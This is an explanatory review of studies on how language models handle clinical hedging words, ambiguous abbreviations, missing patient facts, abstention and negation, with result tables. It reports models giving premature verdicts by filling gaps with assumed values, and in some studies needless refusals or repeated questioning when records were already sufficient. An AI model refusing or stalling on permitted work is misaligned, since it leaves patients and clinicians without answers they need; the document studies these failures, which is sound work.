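A summary can keep the original text's hedging words and still change its meaning. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) reports the percentages that four chatbots assigned to words describing medical risk. The table compares their answers in March 2025 with the average from earlier studies of people.

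| Word | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| Common | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |

The chatbots' estimates nearly agree for "likely" but differ fourfold for "possible". People interpret "possible" as a 43% risk and "likely" as a 72% risk, so a summary that replaces "possible" with "likely" alters the diagnosis, even though both words express doubt.

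The numbers chatbots give for "rare" and "common" could mislead patients who ask about side effects. Under European Commission guidance, a "rare" side effect occurs in at most 0.1% of patients. The chatbots' figures were 16 to 60 times that limit, though still lower than people's own guesses. When Jackson and colleagues varied how serious the illness was and how anxious the patient sounded, the figures changed significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. Without an instruction to give a number, ChatGPT-4o declined to give one 94% of the time and Claude 31% of the time.

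Hedged statements can also become more certain in steps, from "might" to "probably" to "certainly". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether 29 models accept such steps. The questions are about everyday events, not patients. In one, the model is told that Savir might be at the party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. The right answer is no. Other questions involve valid inferences, such as from "probably" to "might", and half of all the questions are negated ("Is it false that...?"). The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models where this was possible.

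Some models answered "yes" to almost every question and others answered mostly "no", so Hasan and colleagues ranked each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" or on those whose right answer is "no", whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 models beat the 50% that coin tosses would achieve. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first with 67.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%.

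Oddly worded questions account for much of this poor performance among the better models. In ordinary English, someone who asks "Does it not follow that...?" expects a "yes", and the models got only 29% of those questions right. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones. The figures for Opus 4.7 were 89% and 87%. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones, and accepting an invalid inference is the more worrying error in a clinical summary. Most of the 29 models remained at or below chance even on the questions without a negation, but many of them are very small.

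A rough estimate from the published averages is that, on plain questions, the 29 models together rejected the step from "probably" to "certain" about 85% of the time. They rejected the step from "might" to "probably" only about half the time, no better than guessing. If models that write summaries have the same weakness, a check that looks only for missing hedges would overlook many of the changes, because a summary that turns "might" into "probably" still contains a hedge.

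### Abbreviations with several meanings

Abbreviations are common in clinical text. In the German hospital letters examined in *Diagnosis decoded*, 92% of the diagnosis sections contained at least one, and "CA" could stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or "circa". In *PLACID*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) describe a case in which a clinician misread "CA", meaning cancer, as cardiac arrest. The patient received unnecessary resuscitation and harmful stimulant drugs, and chemotherapy was delayed.

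To expand an abbreviation, a model has to know the possible meanings and choose between them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) mainly tested whether models knew the meanings, using 100 questions about shorthand from real hospital notes, such as "EOMI" (extraocular movements intact, meaning the eyes move normally). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, got 96% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 83%. On a separate set of 5,887 snippets containing abbreviations with at least two meanings, Llama 3.3 got 76%. Jia and colleagues didn't run Claude on the second set because the answers might have been in its training data.

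Even the 76% may overstate how well the model chooses. Jia and colleagues found that the snippets sometimes contain the answer, as when a note mentions an "enterocutaneous fistula" (an abnormal opening from the gut to the skin) and then calls it an "EC fistula". A program can also score well on multiple-choice tests by always picking the most common meaning.

Aithal and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical set of 100 sentences in which "MS" means multiple sclerosis in 80, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) in 15 and morphine sulfate in 5. A model that always wrote "multiple sclerosis" would be right 80% of the time but would misread every mention of mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. In their own test of 6,299 sentences, fewer than 10% used a less common meaning, so always choosing each abbreviation's most common meaning would have been right about 90% of the time.

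The models in that test were small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, which keeps patient data private. The best general model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.655 for expanding abbreviations it had to find itself, where 1 means an exact match with the answer's wording. Models with medical training reached about 0.81, but on a larger set of sentences and with the abbreviation pointed out to them, so the gain isn't all due to their training. The sentences came from published abstracts, which are tidier than clinical notes and often give more context.

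Aithal and colleagues prompted the models for confidence scores, and some gave 98% for abbreviation expansions that were plainly wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on such scores to decide which abbreviations a person should check. MedGemma did better on one sentence that compared emergency department staff with "SP". Its output covered several possible readings and said the sentence didn't contain enough information to choose between them. This was sensible, but the system's design still required a single expansion.

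### Misspelled and missing words

Typing errors seem to be a smaller problem than lost words. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi et al., 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT on text in which a program had added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound similar ("decease" for "disease"), or deleted words. The models had to judge the mood of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease, or answer questions about medical notes.

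Across 270 comparisons with the undamaged text, performance improved in 14%, fell by less than 5% in 42%, fell by 5% to 50% in 39%, and fell by more than half in 6%. Deletions reduced performance the most. Joshi and colleagues didn't test jargon and left abbreviations to future work, so this apparent robustness can't be assumed to extend to terms such as "MS" or "EOMI".

Some of the score improvements also mean little. For one abstract about gallbladder cancer, the answer key listed "digestive system disease", but the model reasonably chose the category for tumours. When the program garbled words such as "cancer", the model gave the listed answer and its score went up.

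Joshi and colleagues don't separately score the deletion of negations and hedges, which is the most important case here. The program changed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it could delete "denies" or "possible" but would normally have left the "no" in "no fracture". A model can often repair "diabtes" because the misspelling is visible, but if "possible" disappears from "possible pneumonia", the remaining text is fluent and wrong, with no sign that a word is missing.

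### When clinicians disagree too

No model can recover a meaning that the text leaves open, and clinicians often can't either. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a 2015 study in which family doctors in Sydney interpreted the six most common abbreviations in a local hospital's letters. Up to 47% of the doctors misread a given abbreviation, even though they saw each one in context. In another Australian study, from 2021, 254 family doctors and 62 junior hospital doctors interpreted 20 clinically relevant abbreviations inconsistently.

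Doctors also differ over hedges. One of the two family doctors in Rabaey and colleagues' test agreed with the models' combined ranking on 82% of the pairs, and the other on 66%. Disagreement like this limits how well any model can score on "possible", because when two doctors would label a sentence differently, a model that matches one must contradict the other.

Shared rules reduce the disagreement. The three radiologists who labelled reports for Liu and colleagues refined a written guideline before reaching a kappa of 0.84. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* separates loose wording from real doubt more directly. Reviewers reread scan reports against fixed definitions of certainty, without looking at the images again, and the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. Nearly a quarter of the indeterminate reports were therefore unclear only because of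 the radiologist's phrasing. But appendicitis was more common among patients whose reports expressed more certainty, so the wording did carry information about the patient.

A model has good reason to keep the hedges in a radiology report. *The rules of actionable reporting* advises radiologists to express genuine uncertainty but avoid hedging, which it defines as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". A radiologist who has seen the scan can follow that rule, but a model that has only the report can't determine whether "cannot exclude pneumonia" reflects a blurred image or a cautious author. If the image was blurred, deleting the phrase would remove a needed warning. Converting it to a percentage is no safer, given that chatbots' figures for "possible" ranged from 14% to 56%.

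If the rest of the record doesn't explain an ambiguous abbreviation, the model should keep the original wording and flag it, because the next reader may not notice the second meaning. Flagging every abbreviation would make most letters unreadable, so the model should flag only those whose possible meanings would lead to different care. For example, it should flag "history of MS" before an operation, because MS could mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and mitral stenosis changes how an anaesthetist manages the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. If the text is unclear and a database field accepts only "yes" or "no", the model should leave the field empty and show a clinician the original sentence.

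## Can models tell when patient information is missing, and does asking for it help?

Language models often answer a clinical question while a missing fact could still change the answer. Extended reasoning helps them notice such gaps. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to pick which of two patient descriptions contained enough information for a decision, it was wrong 34% of the time without reasoning and 2% with it. Asking for the missing facts can recover much of the lost accuracy, but the gain depends on the questions asked, and some models keep asking when there is nothing left to find out.

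Ordinary medical benchmarks supply every fact the answer needs, so they don't show how models handle missing information. In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that exam questions include the history and test results, whereas a doctor at a first visit has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. They report that models score significantly lower on the same cases when testers withhold some of the information.

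### When a gap in the record matters

For some decisions, anyone can calculate whether a missing piece of patient information matters. Doctors often use scores that give points for certain findings, and treatment is recommended once the total reaches a threshold. One score, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. A total of 2 or more means high risk and is a reason to give anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots.

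| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 2 |

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to define exactly when a case is determinable. S_min is the total if every unknown item scores as low as possible, and S_max is the total if every unknown item scores as high as possible. For a threshold θ, the case is determinable when S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ, because every possible total then falls on the same side of θ. It is undeterminable when S_min < θ ≤ S_max.

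An 80-year-old with heart failure gets 2 points from those two facts. If the record mentions none of the other three items, S_min is 2 and S_max is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. The patient is at high risk whatever the missing facts are.

Suppose a patient has hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, and their age and stroke history are unknown. S_min is 1 and S_max is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the decision has to wait, even though this record has only two missing items and the 80-year-old's has three.

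The calculation also shows when to stop asking. If the second patient reports an earlier stroke, the total is at least 3 and age no longer matters. If there was no stroke, the total is 1 or 2, and the decision depends on age. Missing information can also be irrelevant when the score is low. A 68-year-old with no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke can score at most 1, so asking about blood pressure would not change the decision.

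This applies Huang and colleagues' definition to a sum of points. Few clinical decisions are this clear-cut, and doctors may disagree about whether they know enough to send someone home with chest pain. But the scores are useful for testing models because the right answer is never in dispute.

### Premature answers and needless caution

*ClinDet-Bench*, an earlier test by the same team (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), used scores in the same way. It has 94 short cases for 16 clinical scores, some complete and others with facts removed. Eight models had to say whether each patient met the criterion, did not meet it, or could not be judged. Each model was tested only on scores whose rules it had already explained correctly, so not knowing the rules doesn't account for its errors.

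The models got 93% to 100% of the complete cases right with a plain prompt. The table gives their accuracy on the incomplete cases with that prompt and a cautious one. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned that the user would go to prison over any mistake, and encouraged the model to answer "unable to determine" when unsure.

| Model | Determinable, plain | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, plain | Undeterminable, cautious |
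|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a verdict on nearly nine out of ten of the cases that nobody could have judged. A physician examined all 125 errors that the models made with a third prompt, which asked only for step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had filled a gap with a plausible value and then reached a firm conclusion. In most of these, it assumed that a finding was absent because the case didn't mention it. In another 18 errors, the model either refused to judge because something was missing or chose the more serious verdict as a precaution.

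Watanabe and colleagues' results suggest that models can often give fewer premature answers with only a small increase in needless refusals. Averaged over the eight models, the cautious prompt raised accuracy on undeterminable cases from 45% to 65% and lowered it on determinable ones only from 88% to 86%. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 24 points on undeterminable cases with no loss on determinable ones, but Llama 4 Maverick refused to judge many patients whose records were sufficient. Watanabe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless refusals, because the two kinds of accuracy had a moderate negative correlation (−0.45) across models and prompts. No model had more than about 30 cases of each kind, so a three-point difference in one model's accuracy is a single case.

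In a separate session, each model saw the case again with its own answer and judged whether that answer was right. Keeping only the answers the model endorsed did not improve accuracy on the undeterminable cases.

### The pull of one more fact

ClinDet-Bench created its incomplete cases by removing facts step by step, so the cases with the fewest facts were usually the undeterminable ones. A model could therefore have scored fairly well just by counting facts.

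To separate the two in the later experiment, Watanabe and colleagues built 120 pairs of patient descriptions from 15 scores. Each pair contains one determinable and one undeterminable case with the same number of missing items. The model has to say which case has sufficient information, so guessing would be wrong half the time. They then used each pair in nine versions, 1,080 in all, adding either a relevant fact or some irrelevant text to one of the two cases without changing which was determinable.

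In one pair, the case with enough information to decide is an 80-year-old with heart failure and no diabetes. The other is the patient with hypertension whose age and stroke history are unknown. If the researchers add that this second patient is 68, the possible total narrows from 1–4 to 1–3. The description looks more complete, but the decision still depends on whether the patient has had a stroke.

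The table gives error rates with reasoning switched off and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | Reasoning | No addition | Fact added to determinable case | Fact added to undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Highest | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Highest | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
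| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2% | 22.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 37.5% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Off | 37.5% | 36.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | On | 20.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% |

Every model was biased towards the case with the extra fact. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 made 15 errors in the 120 original pairs, 28 when the fact was added to the undeterminable case and 5 when it was added to the determinable one. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5's errors rose only from 2 to 6 when the fact was added to the undeterminable case. The 95% confidence interval for its bias includes zero, so it may have had no bias left at that setting.

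Irrelevant text had the opposite effect. When a case also mentioned that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis, models without reasoning became less likely to choose it. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong 78% of the time when irrelevant text made the determinable case four times as long. Reasoning removed most of this effect but left much of the pull towards relevant facts, which suggests that cutting irrelevant text from a record before a model reads it would not solve the problem.

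A little reasoning brought most of the benefit. GPT-5.5's error rate on the original pairs was 6.7% at its low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well at medium (10.8%) as at high. Switching reasoning off to save time or money would lose nearly all of this benefit.

This bias could cause harm if a model accepts a long, careful referral letter that omits the one fact that matters, or suggests needless tests when a short note already settles the question. But nobody has yet shown that this happens in practice. The test cases were a few lines of template text, and the prompt stated that one case in each pair was sufficient, which a real user would not do.

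For published scores, a simpler solution is to calculate S_min and S_max with an ordinary program. The program will do this without error as long as the software that reads the note marks an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent.

### Tests of declining to answer

Other tests measure whether a model will decline a question it should not answer. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". The prompt presented this option as a safety-critical choice with consequences for the patient. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

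Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, also removed the correct answers from 500 questions based on US licensing exams and 490 questions from African medical exams. Five leading models still picked a wrong answer on 55% to 81% of the US questions and 53% to 82% of the African ones.

These rates are alarming, but they are weak evidence about how models handle missing context. An exam question with its correct option removed still describes the patient fully, so it tests whether a model will reject every option. A model could do that well and still fail to notice that nobody has asked whether a patient is pregnant.

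Open-ended questions come closer to real use. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to health conversations against criteria written by physicians, some of which reward asking for missing context. Handler and colleagues gave their five models 861 HealthBench questions and judged an average of 30% of the answers inappropriate, meaning that the model gave a definite answer when it should have asked for clarification, declined or referred the person to someone else. The rate was 78% on 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke such mistakes. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors in every model but did not eliminate them.

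In a more direct test, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of each exam question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the decisive facts about the patient, and one with both changes. It recorded how often the models abstained and how unsure they were.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a list of answers that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. A longer list means more uncertainty. They used 30% of the questions to set a probability cutoff, then applied it to the rest. Suppose the cutoff keeps every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If a model gives pneumonia 60%, a blood clot 30% and two other diseases 5% each, its list has two answers. If it gives pneumonia 95%, the list has only one.

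For most models, adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists far more than removing the decisive details did. Their uncertainty therefore depended more on the answer options than on the patient information they were given. Using larger models, worked examples or step-by-step prompts made little difference. However, the method needs probabilities that OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models, so the test leaves out some of the models most likely to detect missing information.

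*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) also found that prompting models to abstain more reduced one error but increased another. It tested whether three models could distinguish complete information, where a missing entry means "no", from partial information, where it leaves the answer unknown. For example, a medication list that a pharmacist has just checked against every prescription is complete, while a patient's recollection is usually partial. With a simple prompt, all three models tended to answer "no" from partial information. Encouraging them to abstain reduced that error but made them treat more of the complete information as inconclusive.

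### Choosing what to ask

Models are better at noticing that information is missing than at judging how much they need. Huang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles and asked how many missing facts they would need to be certain of the answer. The models said "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles, so they almost always noticed that something was missing. But when they needed two facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

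The models were worse at naming the missing facts. No model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. When they could ask one question at a time, many stopped before they had enough information to solve the puzzle.

An irrelevant first question usually made little difference if the model later asked a relevant one. In 12 of 14 models, these conversations ended with enough information nearly as often as those that began with a relevant question, within five percentage points. Continuing to ask questions mattered more when more facts were missing.

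In the clinical cases, the order of the questions mattered as well. A doctor seeing a woman with pelvic pain must first establish whether the pain is acute or chronic, because that determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate in the end, even when they collected every necessary fact. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, still made mistakes when the prompt contained the guidelines' decision trees word for word, and real patients don't always follow such trees.

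### Do follow-up questions improve the diagnosis?

MediQ, a 2024 test by Li and colleagues, gave models part of a patient's case and let them ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) summarises the result: simply prompting the models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and MediQ also leaves limited room for follow-up questions to improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters answers about 60% to 70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the initial information alone.

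In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) report better results from a system that chooses its questions mathematically. They first measured the effect of missing information by sorting the details of 469 published cases into six categories and hiding one category at a time from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024.

| Hidden category | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
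| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
| Imaging results | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

Doctors use symptoms to decide which tests to order, so the small loss for symptoms doesn't mean they matter less in practice. Published cases already include test results, which often point directly to the diagnosis.

MedClarify then tries to recover the missing information. The model lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each and proposes several questions. The system asks a simulated patient the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

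MedClarify measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that splits them into two pairs leaves 1 bit whatever the answer, so it reduces uncertainty by 1 bit. A question that singles out one diagnosis leaves no uncertainty if the answer is "yes" (a 1 in 4 chance), but log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if it is "no". The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the expected reduction is only 0.81 bits. MedClarify adjusts this calculation for related diseases, so that doubt between two forms of pneumonia counts as less uncertainty than doubt between pneumonia and a heart attack.

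A broader search helped in one example, where a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour from acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Without the calculation, the system asked ten questions, mostly about the heart and lungs, and diagnosed a heart problem. With it, MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or drunk alcohol, and diagnosed pancreatitis.

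In the hardest test, the researchers hid all six categories at once. The approximate averages below, taken across the three sources of cases, are based on the differences they report.

| Information available to Llama 3.3 70B | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Complete case | 46% |
| All six categories hidden, no questions | 17% |
| All hidden, ordinary follow-up questions | 38% |
| All hidden, MedClarify's questions | 44% |

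Asking questions recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, and ordinary questions accounted for most of the gain. MedClarify's mathematical selection of questions added about six points, but it mattered more when the researchers hid only one category of information. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* without imaging results, MedClarify improved accuracy by 23.7 points, while ordinary questions improved it by only about one.

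The benefit also depends on the model. On the 129 cases taken from MediQ, MedClarify's question selection raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 48.1% with ordinary questions to 50.4%, a difference of three cases. A stronger model may already choose reasonable questions, although the gain was larger for DeepSeek-R1 (33.3% to 41.1%).

These figures are optimistic because the simulated patient answered from the full case record, so models could recover imaging results by asking for them. A real patient can't report the result of a scan that nobody has done. The simulated patient also gave clear yes-or-no answers, whereas real people are often unsure or contradict themselves.

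MedClarify needed about nine questions per case and the ordinary version almost ten. That many questions may be acceptable in a chat before an appointment but could be dangerous in an emergency. Nobody checked whether the questions were clinically appropriate. Even with a complete case, the model was wrong more often than right.

### Decide, ask or defer

A model that lacks information can ask for more or defer to a clinician, but tests that offer only "answer" or "abstain" don't distinguish between the two. Yang and Wu let models diagnose, ask or defer. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much was still hidden. A model that asked could choose one item from a list of the hidden facts, and then had to diagnose or defer.

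| Model | Decided at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked with nothing left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 25 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 1 of 50 |

At least two of the models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. A hospital that switched from one model to another could see a large change in how many cases reach its clinicians, even if both scored similarly on medical exams. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.6 Terra ran without reasoning and the other two ran on their providers' default settings.

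Yang and Wu compared Qwen's results on the same 200 situations with and without the option to ask for more information. Qwen often asked when it could, and its results were worse than when it could only diagnose or abstain.

| Qwen's final result | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
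| Asked with nothing left to reveal | 0 | 25 |

The option to ask reduced correct diagnoses by 27 overall and wrong ones by only two. In the 50 situations with all the evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but Qwen made far fewer diagnoses of any kind because it asked for more information in half of those situations.

Qwen's questions were not clearly useful either. In 105 situations, Yang and Wu compared giving Qwen the fact it asked for with giving it one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen made a diagnosis more often after getting the fact it asked for (68% against 57%), but those diagnoses were no more accurate (65% against 67%). In the 81 situations where the two facts differed, Qwen's choice led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times. As with the bias towards cases with more facts, the requested fact seems to have made Qwen more likely to commit to a diagnosis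 without improving its accuracy.

The experiment can't show which requests were unreasonable, because the synthetic records include a correct diagnosis but not the point at which a doctor would have had enough information. A cautious doctor might still want to ask something after hearing everything in a short record. One question may also have been too few, given that MedClarify usually asked about nine.

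### What people tell chatbots

Members of the public have to decide for themselves which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios with symptoms, details of the person's life and a medical history. One describes a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another describes a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026).

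Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a comparison group that used none of these models. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the chatbots did not help people make better decisions than they would with other methods, such as an internet search. Bean and colleagues go further in their own summary, telling readers they are better off with a search or their own judgment.

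All three models date from 2024, so the result provides little evidence of how accurate today's chatbots are. The trial also measured the whole exchange, so the overall result doesn't show whether participants failed because they left out an important symptom, got a bad answer or misunderstood a good one. But unlike tests with simulated patients, the trial required people without medical training to work out which parts of a long scenario were worth typing.

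Real chats show the same difficulty. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public sets of chatbot logs. Users' messages averaged 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation.

People sometimes mentioned important facts late. One person asked how to reduce a laboratory value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. Others asked for recommendations and later said that a clinician had already ruled those out. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples but don't estimate how common this is. Many questions, such as "What is a vasectomy?", need no personal details.

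They found that the user wrote only one message in 55% of the conversations, which limits how much a chatbot can ask in practice. Some of these people may have left satisfied, and a good question might have kept others talking, but a chatbot that replies only with questions risks leaving many of them with no advice. A safer first reply would give the advice that holds whatever the missing facts are, then ask for the fact most likely to change any further advice. For example, a chatbot should tell a woman with sudden, severe lower abdominal pain that she needs urgent care before asking whether she could be pregnant.

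## Why do models make these errors?

Small language models usually register the word "not", but often answer as though it weren't there. Two research teams have traced this failure inside several models, so it is the best explained of these errors. It is less certain why models overlook missing information and invent facts. One theory is that a missing line gives a model nothing to attend to. Another is that developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing over answering "not stated". All the research that looked inside models used non-clinical text, so applying it to patients' records requires some inference.

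### How a "not" gets lost

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other would replace "indeed" with "not". A model chooses its next word by scoring every candidate. Zhou and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if the right answer ("frog" for the first, "dog" for the second) scored higher than the other, so guessing would be right half the time. They also measured sensitivity, which is how often the "not" moved the two scores in the right direction, even if it didn't change which was higher.

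| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

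The models did little better than chance on negated prompts, with completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". But the "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so some part of each model was responding to it.

These models pass text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. The next word depends on what has accumulated at the last position. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou and colleagues found roughly this sequence:

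1. By layer 4, attention has carried information about "not" to the word being negated, "amphibian". From that position alone, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads bring a representation of the negated concept to the end of the prompt. For "not gas" it favours words like "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America". The same layers also push down words related to the original concept, but less often.
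3. Around layer 17, other attention heads promote the ordinary association anyway, which for "amphibian" is "frog".
4. From about layer 17 to layer 25, MLPs turn the negated concept into specific candidate answers.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of two methods for the second step. A model might represent "not an amphibian" as a concept, or it might list animals and remove the amphibians without representing that concept. Words fitting the negated concept appeared in over 80% of prompts, and suppressed words in only a little over 30%.

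To test which attention heads mattered, the researchers switched off groups of them by letting them attend only to the first token and the current one. Attention already went mostly to those two positions (64% to 80% on average), so this was a fairly mild change. Switching off the heads around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching off those around layer 17 improved it. The last column of the table shows the effect of switching off all attention from a chosen layer onwards.

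These experiments are good evidence that late attention heads cause some of the errors, but they leave many unexplained. Zhou and colleagues reported results from the best layer for each model, and the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The evidence for the fourth step is weaker, because they inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found readable features in only eight.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Across versions of OLMo 2 that its developers released from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then partly recovered.

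### When the first answer is too strong

The later study by Yoon and colleagues suggests that the correction itself can be too weak. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the eight models tested, changed its originally correct answer in only 28.9% of cases when "not" was added to the question. Gemma 3 27B, the best, did so in 62.6%. Smaller Gemma models changed their answers less often, at 47.4% for the 12B version and 39.1% for the 4B version.

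When an answer did change, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city in place of Madrid. Yoon and colleagues traced how four of the open models did this. Some attention heads gave less weight to the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain", while certain neurons promoted a default replacement, such as "Paris". The default stayed much the same whatever the original answer was, so it didn't help when the original answer was already Paris. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53% of the time when its default differed from the original answer, but only 34% when the two were the same.

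In one important head of that model, attention to the words pointing to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the change in the selected neurons corrected about 41% of the failures. The evidence is less consistent for other models. When Yoon and colleagues removed the average effect of "not" at layer 24, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, up from 5%. The same edit made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, where an earlier layer mattered more.

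The two accounts differ on whether a separate shortcut overrides the negation or the negation is too weak from the start. In both, the model is most likely to mishandle "not" where the ordinary association is strong. This would help explain why models label "no fracture" more reliably than they answer negated questions. Labeling requires little more than the first step, in which the "not" reaches the negated word, while answering also depends on all the later steps.

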